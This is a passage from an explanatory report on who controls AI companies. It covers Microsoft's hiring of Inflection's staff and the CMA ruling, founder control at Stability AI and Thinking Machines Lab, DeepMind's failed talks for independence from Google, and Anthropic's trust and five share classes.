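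Microsoft's payment would cover only 37% of this. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* explains that Inflection also used cash it still had. Some investors may have received no cash, because Hu and Varghese of Reuters wrote that the fee was for the investment firms Greylock and Dragoneer and "some other investors".

### Why Microsoft needed the investors' consent

An employee who changes jobs doesn't need permission from the old employer's shareholders. California, where many AI researchers work, does not enforce most agreements that forbid people to join a competitor. But a company can sue over stolen trade secrets, and it may have a claim against founders who, while they still owe it a duty of loyalty, help a competitor recruit its whole staff. Shareholders might pursue such a claim even if the directors did not want to.

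Microsoft therefore asked Inflection and its shareholders to waive any claims over the hiring. The CMA found that all the job offers were conditional on this waiver. Although the shareholders could not make anyone stay, their formal authority let them make the departure legally risky, and Microsoft was willing to pay to remove that risk.

Inflection's shareholders were not in a strong position to ask for more. Suleyman said the company had not found an effective business model (Daily Maverick, 2024). The CMA ranked Pi tenth among 14 chatbots by visits from the UK, with less than 5% of the total and no sign of catching up. Shareholders who refused to sign would have kept a stake in a company whose founders wanted to leave and whose product was struggling. A 10% return was modest for a start-up worth $4 billion a year earlier, but much better than a likely loss.

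Hoffman was on both sides of the deal, as a co-founder of Inflection and a member of Microsoft's board. Fortune listed this among the questions the deal raised. Hoffman wrote that all of Inflection's investors would have a good outcome. The reported payments support his claim, but they don't show whether a board without this connection to Microsoft would have got a better price.

Inflection's board could still run a company. It appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day of the announcement and shifted the company's focus from consumers to businesses. Inflection kept its models and could license them to others, but it needed Microsoft's help to carry on. Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit, loosened the conditions on it, and agreed to lend back some of the former employees for technical support. In August 2024 Inflection limited free use of Pi to reduce the load on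 its computer chips.

### When hiring a team counts as a merger

The CMA had to decide whether UK merger law covered the deal. The law applies when two "enterprises" come under common ownership or control, and it defines an enterprise as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Microsoft said it had only hired workers on the labour market, as any employer may, and had not acquired an enterprise. It argued that people had resigned and accepted offers individually, that there was no minimum number who had to come, and that Inflection still owned its products.

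The CMA disagreed because the employees arrived with shared projects, priorities and ways of working, and could continue their work on consumer AI at Microsoft immediately. A company that hired 70 equally good people who had never worked together would not get this. The CMA added that AI technology becomes obsolete so quickly that intellectual property is unlikely to keep its value without a team to develop it. It concluded that acquiring a team with the relevant know-how, "even without further assets", may count as a merger.

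This is strong official support for treating staff as a critical resource. The CMA was deciding whether it had jurisdiction, not who has power inside companies, but after reviewing internal documents from both businesses, it largely agreed with Rajan and Zingales about how much a company depends on its people.

The deal met the CMA's 25% threshold, measured by UK visits to chatbots, only because the CMA counted visits to OpenAI's ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share. Microsoft's Copilot and Inflection's Pi each had at most 5% of visits. A cloud company without a partner like OpenAI could perhaps hire a similar team without meeting the threshold.

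The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024. It judged that Pi had not been a serious competitor to Copilot or ChatGPT, so losing it would not substantially reduce competition. Ronan Scanlan, a lawyer quoted by the law firm Steptoe, warned that the ruling could force a "vast number of companies" to consider whether hiring employees is a merger. The CMA stressed that each case depends on its facts, and few employers hire nearly all of a company's staff and also license its technology. However, the CMA did not specify in its ruling how many employees count as a team.

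The ruling would not help a board much in a crisis. The CMA protects competition, so it has no reason to keep a team in place merely because the company's directors want it to stay. It also opened its formal investigation in July 2024, four months after the team had moved, which would be too late in a crisis like OpenAI's in 2023, when the directors had five days.

Google did something similar in July 2025, when it hired the chief executive and some researchers of Windsurf, a maker of AI coding tools, and reportedly paid about $2.4 billion in a deal that included a non-exclusive licence. Most of Windsurf's staff stayed, and within days another start-up, Cognition, agreed to buy what remained of the company.

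### Stability AI: a founder nobody could outvote

Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, co-founded Stability AI in London in 2019. The company became famous in August 2022 for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions. A month later the investment firms Coatue and Lightspeed led a $101 million funding round that valued the company at $1 billion. *Inside the $1 billion love affair* (Mathews and Garfinkle, 2024) uses interviews with 20 people and hundreds of pages of documents to trace how the relationship broke down.

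The new investors had bought only about a tenth of the company. Mostaque owned at least 75% of the shares, according to UK filings cited by BNN Bloomberg (2024). In a UK company, 75% of the votes is normally enough to rewrite the articles of association, the company's basic rules. Mostaque told Mathews and Garfinkle that he controlled the board and that nobody could remove him.

Coatue's representative on the board, Sri Viswanath, wanted a new chief executive by the end of January 2023, about four months after Coatue invested. Former employees said the company lacked a clear structure or strategy. Mostaque replied that a defined business strategy would have been "weird" for such a young technology company, and blamed some of the trouble on leaders he had chosen badly and then fired.

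By October 2023 Viswanath had left the board, and Lightspeed's partner had given up his right to observe its meetings. Fortune (2023) reported that one person attributed Viswanath's departure to a conflict of interest, because the chipmaker Intel was investing in Stability AI while Coatue had a large stake in Intel's competitor AMD. Mostaque remained on the board with three directors who might have restrained him, but two of them were executives who worked for him and the third was an early investor.

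Coatue then wrote to the company's leaders on 24 October, calling on Mostaque to resign and the company to discuss a sale. It also asked that non-executive directors approve future bonuses. Mostaque said the board had always approved such payments. The letter had no legal force, and he remained chief executive for another five months.

The letter did more damage after it leaked, because potential investors then knew that one of the company's main backers had lost confidence in its chief executive. Coatue could not take back its investment and had given up its board vote by leaving, but its public criticism made it harder for Mostaque to find other investors.

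### Cash, computing bills and departures

Stability AI needed other investors because its models were expensive to train and run. It had fallen behind on payments to Amazon's cloud service before Coatue and Lightspeed invested in 2022, and a former employee said that it paid off the backlog only after they did. In 2023 its computing costs rose again and its cash dwindled. Lightspeed told the company that it was surprised by how little cash was left, and that some recent figures did not match what it had heard earlier.

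Stability AI had been trying to raise another large sum during 2023, reportedly at a valuation of about $4 billion, though Mostaque disputes that any formal valuation discussions took place. Several investment firms met him and declined to invest. According to a former employee, he kept promising that confidential documents for investors would be ready in two weeks. Mostaque said that existing and strategic investors who asked for the documents received them. Intel and the server manufacturer Supermicro did invest around the end of the year, but unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Stability AI had no cloud company as an investor.

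The computing bills seem to have hurt Mostaque mainly by using up this money. Mathews and Garfinkle do not describe Amazon or any other supplier demanding his resignation. A supplier has no vote, but it wouldn't have to make that demand. It can refuse to provide more computing until the customer pays, and a majority shareholder cannot vote to postpone the bill.

Employees were also leaving. Fortune reported that several senior hires left soon after joining because of the disorganised culture under Mostaque. Ed Newton-Rex, who led audio work, resigned because he disagreed with the company's approach to copyrighted training data. These people left at different times and for different reasons, so Stability AI's directors could not have stopped the departures with a single concession. OpenAI's employees, by contrast, threatened to resign together unless the board met one demand.

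Mostaque resigned on 23 March 2024. In a post quoted by Dataconomy (2024), he wrote, "My shares have majority of vote". He said he had chosen to step down because the concentration of power in AI was bad for everyone. He also told Mathews and Garfinkle that he had been thinking about leaving for a month and that there were "better CEOs than me to scale a business".

The share filings support Mostaque's claim that nobody could force him out, but the investors' campaign may still have mattered. If he had stayed, he would have had to raise money for a company with rising costs, repeated departures and a public dispute with its best-known investors. Coatue's pressure failed for months while he could still rely on his votes, and it probably became more effective as the cash ran down. Only Mostaque knows how much each problem influenced him, but the shortage of money made the others harder to solve.

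After Mostaque left, the board appointed two executives as interim leaders. In June 2024 the company named Prem Akkaraju chief executive and raised about $80 million from investors including Sean Parker, an early backer of Facebook. An existing investor had told Mathews and Garfinkle that new backers were unlikely even with Mostaque gone. The funding suggests that Mostaque's presence had become an obstacle to raising money, although the new investors may have received much better terms than he would have accepted.

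Mostaque remained the controlling shareholder for several months after he resigned as chief executive, so he probably still had the formal authority to replace the directors who were rebuilding the company without him. In October 2024, UK filings showed that he had given up his controlling shares, according to Bloomberg Law's *Stability AI Is No Longer Controlled by Former CEO Mostaque* (2024).

### Thinking Machines Lab: a deciding vote on the board

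Mira Murati, OpenAI's interim chief executive for a weekend in November 2023, left the company in September 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab as a public benefit corporation in February 2025. Her vote on its board reportedly outweighs those of the other directors combined, which would prevent them from dismissing her as OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman.

Investors put $2 billion into the company in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion. Cadena 3's *Accel busca liderar una ronda de financiamiento de $1.000 millones* attributes this largely to the reputation of Murati and the former OpenAI researchers around her. Barret Zoph, a co-founder and the chief technology officer, was one of these researchers.

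On Wednesday, 14 January 2026, Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with Zoph and that Soumith Chintala would replace him. About an hour later Fidji Simo, a senior OpenAI executive, announced that OpenAI had hired Zoph, his fellow co-founder Luke Metz and their colleague Sam Schoenholz. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hires Three Staffers From Mira Murati’s AI Startup* (2026) reported that Simo wrote that the move had been "in the works for several weeks".

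Thinking Machines and OpenAI disagree about why Zoph left. Murati told her staff that she had fired him for poor performance and for speaking with competitors, a person familiar with the matter told Woo and Palazzolo (*Thinking Machines Exodus Tests Investor Appetite for a $50 Billion Valuation*). Drew, also of The Information, reported that the reason was "unethical" conduct. Sources close to Thinking Machines alleged that Zoph had shared confidential information with rivals. According to Gizmodo, Simo told OpenAI's staff in a memo that Zoph had said on Monday, two days before Murati fired him, that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his ethics.

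Nobody has publicly proved the allegation about confidential information, and Zoph did not respond to WIRED's requests for comment. Some of the other details are easier to reconcile. A repost of WIRED's *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab* cites a source who said that Murati fired Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. She could have known since Monday that he might leave, but not where he would go. He could also have been talking to OpenAI for weeks while his employer was unhappy with him for other reasons.

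Murati's authority under the company's rules worked as intended. She dismissed an executive, Zoph, and named his successor on the same day, and her deciding vote meant that no group of directors could have stopped her. According to OpenAI, Zoph was already likely to leave, so the dismissal changed little. Murati's company says she had good reason to fire him, but she also lost Metz and Schoenholz, and her vote did not help her keep them.

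### Losing researchers and raising more money

The departures came while Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a valuation of about $50 billion, in a round that later stalled. Cadena 3 reports that Lilian Weng, another co-founder, also returned to OpenAI. In November, Стаценко (2026) reported in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta.

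The company also hired people, and its staff had grown back to about 200 by July 2026, according to Telegrafi's *Thinking Machines prezanton Inkling, një model gjigant i hapur*. In March it had also signed an agreement for a gigawatt of computing capacity based on Nvidia's chips. Without that capacity and the $2 billion it had already raised, the company would have found it much harder to attract replacements.

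In July Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling, its first large model, whose weights anyone can download. The company's *Inkling* (2026) says that this was not the strongest model available. But it scored 41 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best result for a downloadable model from an American developer at the time, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model*. The best Chinese models were still ahead, and the company used one of them, Kimi K2.5, to produce some of its training data. So Thinking Machines could still build a competitive model six months after losing its technical chief, though we can't know how good it would have been if he had stayed.

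Investors have remained interested too. In September 2026, Thinking Machines was discussing a round of $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of which would come from Nvidia, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026), which cited The Information. By 9 November, it was close to raising $5 billion in a round led by the investment firm Accel, at a valuation of $40 billion before the new money, according to *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026). The deal had not closed, and both Accel and Thinking Machines declined to comment.

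That valuation is more than three times the $12 billion of 2025, but below the $50 billion the company had wanted. The departures may have lowered the price, although investors could have had many other reasons to refuse $50 billion. Cadena 3 reports annual revenue of more than $100 million, so the investors would be paying up to 400 times revenue. Most of that price is for products that the company's researchers have yet to build, and they could leave before building them.

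If Nvidia supplies half the money, Thinking Machines will depend on one company for both its chips and much of its funding. Murati's vote would not protect her if Nvidia delayed chips or declined to invest again. In June she argued publicly that AI has too few structural checks (Dina, 2026, *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product*). Her board seems to provide few checks on her, so employees, investors and Nvidia may provide stronger ones.

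### What the votes could not secure

Inflection remained largely intact as a legal entity, with directors, shareholders, intellectual property, a new chief executive and a cheaper business plan, but for a while it had to borrow its former engineers from Microsoft. A board can therefore keep full formal authority over a company that has lost much of its ability to develop AI.

Inflection and Thinking Machines differ mainly in how many people left at once. Thinking Machines lost three people in one day and had enough money, computing capacity and remaining researchers to recover. Inflection lost almost everyone, including the people who could have trained replacements. Stability AI lost people more gradually, but it had too little money to persuade them to stay.

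Mostaque and Murati each had more formal control than OpenAI's directors had in 2023. Their votes protected them from dismissal, and Murati's let her replace an executive within hours. But staff, investors and creditors could still withdraw without a vote, because a controlling vote binds only the people who have agreed to it. It does not oblige a researcher to turn down another job or a cloud company to keep serving a customer that has not paid.

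Governance was not the only cause of these losses. Inflection had few users, and Stability AI struggled to make money from its popular models. Companies in this position often lose employees and investors, whoever holds the votes. A board that gives up revenue for safety may start with a much stronger business, but it will make some of the same problems worse. The company will have less money to pay its researchers and less to offer new investors, while its competitors can keep hiring.

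## DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

Mostaque and Murati had the votes at their companies but could not keep all the people or money they needed. The founders of DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, had almost the reverse problem. Hundreds of leading researchers were loyal to them, but Google owned the company, covered its losses and gave it access to computing capacity. The founders negotiated for years for a legal structure that would have made DeepMind more independent, but the talks failed in 2021.

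### The sale and the promised ethics board

Demis Hassabis, a former games designer, founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman to build AGI. Google bought the company for about $600 million, but Hassabis did not have to sell. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that DeepMind had plenty of cash and that Hassabis had sketched out a plan to fund its research by designing games. The article appeared in The Economist's magazine 1843 in 2019 and draws on 25 sources, most of them anonymous.

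Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. According to a person familiar with the deal, the two companies signed a contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, that gave control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it might exist, to a panel called the Ethics Board. The same person told Hodson that this was "solid legal backing" for DeepMind to keep control of the technology. Another source said all three founders sat on the panel. DeepMind did not publish the members' names and refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

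The agreement had two weaknesses even on this favourable account. The panel had authority only over AGI, which nobody had built, so it may never have had anything to rule on, and Hodson reports no ruling. A panel of this kind also cannot influence the steps that lead to AGI, such as which products use the research or how fast the work proceeds.

It is also unclear who could have enforced the agreement. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show that Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all resigned as statutory directors, the people who run a company under UK law, on 24 January 2014, and that three others replaced them. CompTrack's *DeepMind Technologies Limited*, a copy of data from the UK company register, lists a parent company with the right to appoint and remove the directors. If Google had broken the agreement, DeepMind could have sued only with the approval of directors chosen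 by its owner. The founders would have been better protected if they had signed the agreement personally, but Hodson does not say whether they did.

### How Google took over DeepMind Health

Google showed in November 2018 how easily it could reorganise DeepMind. Suleyman ran the DeepMind Health division, which was developing Streams, a program to warn hospital doctors when a patient's condition worsened. He had signed agreements with four large hospitals in Britain's National Health Service. On 8 November Google announced its own health division, and five days later news came that Google would absorb DeepMind Health.

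DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice of Google's takeover of its health team. It said everyone involved had agreed that combining the work made sense, but people close to the team said the takeover had angered employees and more of them planned to leave. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. DeepMind said the hospitals' contracts would move to Google only with the hospitals' consent. Unlike DeepMind, which Google owned, the hospitals were separate organisations with their own contracts, so they could refuse.

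DeepMind Health also had an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from British health care and technology. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. Several people familiar with the event said he left because he thought the panel was mostly for show, and that Suleyman, a DeepMind founder, had scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind said it did not recall this. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, argued that it had provided "more radical governance" than Bracken expected, because its members could speak openly and had no duty of confidentiality. If the account of Bracken's request is right, Suleyman was unwilling to give his own reviewers binding powers even though he wanted binding limits on Google.

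### What the founders asked for

In May 2021, Parmy Olson of The Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's founders had been negotiating with Google for more autonomy. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, adds that they proposed a partial spin-out.

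A parent normally keeps some shares after a partial spin-out, so Google could still have voted on DeepMind's directors, though perhaps alongside other owners. Under a nonprofit structure, Google would probably have had no vote on the directors and could have influenced DeepMind only through money and computing. Microsoft was in roughly this position at OpenAI in 2023.

In late April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that the talks were over. Singh writes that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had called them off. Hassabis also said that an ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its applications, and that senior Google executives would fill most of the seats.

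This board had a wider remit than the one in the 2013 agreement because it could review work far less advanced than AGI, but most of its members worked for the company it was supposed to restrain. This arrangement is hard to reconcile with the account of Hodson's source, who had described a contract strong enough to keep AGI out of Google's sole control. Perhaps the old agreement still applied to AGI and the new board handled everything else. But the founders kept negotiating for years after signing that agreement, which suggests they did not think it protected them enough.

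Google most likely refused for commercial reasons. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* says that Google covered DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted to make money from its researchers. Under a nonprofit structure, Google might have kept funding DeepMind while an independent board decided which of its work Google could use.

### What DeepMind cost

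DeepMind's accounts show how much money from Alphabet it would have had to replace as an independent company. The table combines figures from DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2018), Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* and *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount*, and ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*.

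| Year | Revenue | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | £40 million | −£94 million |
| 2017 | £54 million | −£302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | −£470 million |
| 2019 | £266 million | −£477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | +£44 million |

DeepMind lost about £1.34 billion in the first four of these years. By the end of 2018 it had £1.04 billion of debt due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, according to City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019 Google waived a £1.1 billion loan. None of these reports describes Google using the debt as a threat, but DeepMind could not have repaid it without Google's help.

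The losses understate how much DeepMind depended on its owner, because its revenue also came from Google. DeepMind's *Report and Financial Statements* (2020) shows that other companies in the group paid all of the £266 million it earned in 2019. Adding the loss gives a rough cost of running DeepMind that year:

£266 million + £477 million = £743 million

This was about $1 billion at the exchange rate when DeepMind filed the accounts. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, made the same year, would have funded DeepMind for about a year. Researchers' pay was the largest known cost, at £473 million. But the accounts quoted in AIwire's *DeepMind, Google’s AI Unit, Reports Big Loss* (2020) also attribute the rise in spending to technical infrastructure, and a company outside Google would have had to buy or rent its own.

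DeepMind's 2020 profit did not make it much more independent. Its revenue had tripled because Google's companies paid it more, and ITPro mentions suspicions of creative accounting. A group can decide within broad limits what its companies charge one another, so profits earned entirely inside the group are weak evidence that DeepMind could have found outside customers. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2021, the year the talks ended, shows that the group paid it about £1.265 billion that year.

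Google also promised in writing to keep DeepMind able to pay its debts, for at least twelve months at a time. DeepMind's directors still relied on this promise in its 2024 accounts, even after a profit of £174 million.

The bookseller Mondadori Store's description of Olson's later book *Supremacy* presents both DeepMind's deal with Google and OpenAI's deal with Microsoft as money in exchange for "the most powerful seats at the table". This fits DeepMind better, because Google owned it and did not need to persuade an independent board, whereas Microsoft had to influence OpenAI's board from outside.

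### Why the researchers' loyalty was not enough

Hodson thought in 2019 that Hassabis had "considerable power" over Google as long as his researchers stayed loyal to him. Many felt closer to him and his mission than to the parent company, and Google preferred having them at DeepMind to having them at Facebook or Apple. By Rajan and Zingales's reasoning, the founders' access to this critical resource should have given them bargaining power.

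Hassabis kept DeepMind in London and ran his own research programme, and Hodson wrote that Google had interfered little outside DeepMind's health work. Larry Page, the Google co-founder who then ran Alphabet, was sympathetic to DeepMind's work. Hassabis therefore had a lot of real power over research, but it depended on Google's continued approval. Page stepped down in December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, took over Alphabet as well.

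Google would have given up much more by granting DeepMind independence than by letting Hassabis choose his research. It would have lost some control over all of DeepMind's future work, after already covering more than £1 billion of the lab's losses. Refusing would have hurt Google only if the founders and many researchers left, and even then Google would have kept DeepMind's existing technology, its own data centres and Google Brain, a second AI research group.

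If the founders had left, they would have had to start again. Hassabis's shares from the sale were probably worth around £100 million, and a source told Hodson that Alphabet had made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with their money. Hodson doubted that money alone would keep Hassabis, who seemed to value it mainly as a way to pursue his research. But leaving would also have meant losing the code, the computers and hundreds of millions of pounds a year. Google could reasonably conclude that Hassabis, whom it most wanted to keep, was unlikely to leave.

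OpenAI's employees had a much better alternative in 2023, because they could have continued much of their work at Microsoft. DeepMind's founders would have had to threaten Google, which held the technology and the computers. Facebook or Apple could have paid them, but the founders objected to control by any single corporation, so moving there would have defeated the purpose. They needed a funder willing to spend around $1 billion a year without demanding control.

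DeepMind's founders probably had the most leverage before the sale. In 2013 Hassabis could refuse to sell and keep running a company that had money in the bank, and he used that freedom to get the Review Agreement. Once Google owned DeepMind, it could let the talks drag on with little harm to itself, while DeepMind's work became more expensive every year.

### The merger with Google Brain and control today

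In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an attempt to avoid falling behind in the AI race. Hassabis, who had failed to separate DeepMind from Google, became chief executive of the combined unit, Google DeepMind, and led far more of Google's AI work than before. Google DeepMind announced a Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research.

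The original company, DeepMind Technologies, still exists, but very little remains in it that could become independent. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024 lists two directors, neither a founder. One, Kenneth Yi, joined the board on the day the founders resigned in 2014. Other Alphabet companies employ the whole workforce and provide all the revenue. Management reports to Alphabet's board on research collaborations and compliance, and DeepMind's two directors receive the same information. If the directors defied Alphabet, it could replace them, and in the meantime their company would have no staff or income of its own.

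In August 2026 Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He said he wanted time to "focus on the big picture". Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over the unit and reports to Pichai. Axios mentions no vote or veto for the chairman, so if Hassabis objects to a model's release, he will probably have to rely on his reputation and his access to Pichai.

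Google has meanwhile faced the kind of departures that once gave the founders some bargaining power. Fortune (2026) reported in January that David Silver, a leading DeepMind researcher, was leaving to found a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. By August several other top researchers had joined competitors, and a new model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late. Some company sources told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. Such losses can delay Google's products, but people who leave separately, for different employers, cannot easily demand a new legal structure in return for staying.

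Leaving has also become easier to finance. In 2021, DeepMind's founders would have been asking investors for an unusually large sum. In 2026, investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in a single round, and they might well have considered funding an independent DeepMind. On the day of Hassabis's announcement, Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that he and three senior colleagues were leaving to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. By leaving, he got the separate legal structure that DeepMind's founders had failed to negotiate from inside Google. Google will invest in Discovery Loop and supply its cloud computing, as it does for Anthropic, so the new company will still depend on Google for some of its money and computers.

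## Anthropic: a trust, seven founders and public shareholders

Like Jeff Dean, Anthropic's founders left a larger AI developer to start a public benefit corporation. They had worked at OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They have since divided the right to choose its directors between themselves and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, it offered public investors a share of its profits but very little say in who runs it.

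### How the trust gained its seats

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) in 2023. The main power of its five trustees, who do not run the company, is to elect and remove directors. Anthropic phased this power in over several years. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, citing a document from September 2023, describes time and funding milestones that would give the trust a majority of the board within four years.

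In May 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board, according to *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (Advanced Television, 2025). By October 2026 the trust had the right to elect four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), which cites the charter Anthropic used before the listing. The trust's other directors were Chris Liddell, a former chief financial officer of Microsoft, and Vas Narasimhan of the drug company Novartis. Its fourth seat had been empty since May.

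The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor founders vote on them. But the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

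*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists four trustees and an empty fifth seat at the time of the public filing in October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, joined in June, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

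The blog thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. That seems fair, since none of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research. Trustees who mainly choose directors may not need that background if they have good advisers. But at least two of them run other organisations, so they probably depend on Anthropic's executives for much of what they know about its models. If so, their real authority is smaller than their formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

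The trustees have one clear advantage over the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth is mostly OpenAI shares. The trust's share in Anthropic pays nothing and the trustees cannot sell it, so a safety decision that lowers Anthropic's value does not make the trust poorer.

### The early criticism

Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The clause was useful because nobody had tried this kind of trust before and the trustees might turn out to be incompetent. But Anthropic did not say how large the supermajority had to be, so critics couldn't tell whether it would take nearly every investor or only a few big ones. Some also worried about a provision that allowed the company and long-standing stockholders to enforce the trust agreement, though this may only let them sue trustees who break its rules.

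The charter that loops examined did not let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several share classes. loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the trust agreement. By early October 2026, Anthropic had not published that agreement or a separate voting agreement that could restrict whom the trust appoints.

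The early critics were right to ask for the documents, but that doesn't mean investors could easily have abolished the trust. According to Stokel-Walker, changing the structure described in the prospectus requires substantial agreement from several parties.

### Five classes of shares

The prospectus divides Anthropic's stock into five classes. This table combines the accounts of Lichtenberg, thezvi and NDTV Profit.

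| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
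| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the "Class T" directors | No |

General matters include electing every director the trust does not choose. The Class F share is an extreme kind of *supervoting share*, a share with more votes than its economic stake would give. It carries 50.1% of the votes however many Class A shares Anthropic issues, so the company can raise money without weakening the founders' control.

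Founder LLC holds the Class F share. Its members are Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board; and Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote, and four of them can normally decide how to vote the share, although some decisions need a larger majority. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

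Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F votes generally split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. If Class A holders voted 60 to 40 for a proposal, the Class F votes would also split 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass. When the founders are deadlocked, the Class A holders therefore decide the outcome. With seven founders, a deadlock would require an abstention or an absence, but if one founder left, the remaining six could split evenly.

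The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. The Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, or about 5% of the company, which implies roughly 17 billion shares in total. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists individual Class A holdings for the founders that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. The founders therefore own about a tenth of the company. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of Anthropic and, if nothing else changes, still in control of 50.1% of the general vote.

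A founder can give away up to 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote. But founders lose their place in the LLC if they quit, die or sell too many shares, or if the others remove them for cause, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, which describes a draft of the prospectus. Unlike the trust's share, which has no expiry date, the Class F share starts to expire when fewer than three founders remain for 90 days in a row. Anthropic takes it back without payment after another 450 days.

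Amazon and Google cannot use their Class N shares to choose directors, so their influence depends on their other dealings with Anthropic, especially as suppliers of computing capacity that it has promised to buy over several years. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares become Class A and gain votes. This would reduce the voting power of other Class A holders, who share 49.9% of the vote, but not that of the founders.

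### Who controls the seventh seat

Stokel-Walker writes that the trust can appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, and The Straits Times gives the same division of seats. According to a more detailed Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects three directors on its own and stockholders elect another three, with the founders' 50.1% deciding the stockholder vote. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

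These accounts are consistent if the seventh seat is formally one of the trust's four. Under the prospectus, the trust "generally" has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, and the word "generally" would allow for the seventh seat as an exception. thezvi, who read the prospectus separately, also writes that one of the trust's seats is "trickier" than the others. The Associated Press version therefore better describes who decides. The trust controls three seats and the founders control three, and neither can fill the seventh alone.

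This makes the nominating committee very important. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to oversee nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder or group has more than half the votes in director elections. Anthropic counts as a controlled company because the trust can elect a majority of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. The exemption can help the founders control the nominating committee, which has a veto over the trust's fourth director.

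If the committee rejects every nominee, the seat stays empty and the board can split three to three. Under the pre-listing charter, the chief executive broke ties as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If Anthropic kept that rule, the founders would win most tied votes, so an empty seat could hurt them less than it would hurt the trust.

Even without the tie-break, the trust's three directors can block a merger with a tied vote, but they may not be able to block a model release that way. A merger needs the board's approval, so a tie stops it. Releasing a model may not need a vote. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring executives to defer to the board on such decisions. If management can release a model on its own authority, the trust's three directors will need one more vote to form a majority and stop it.

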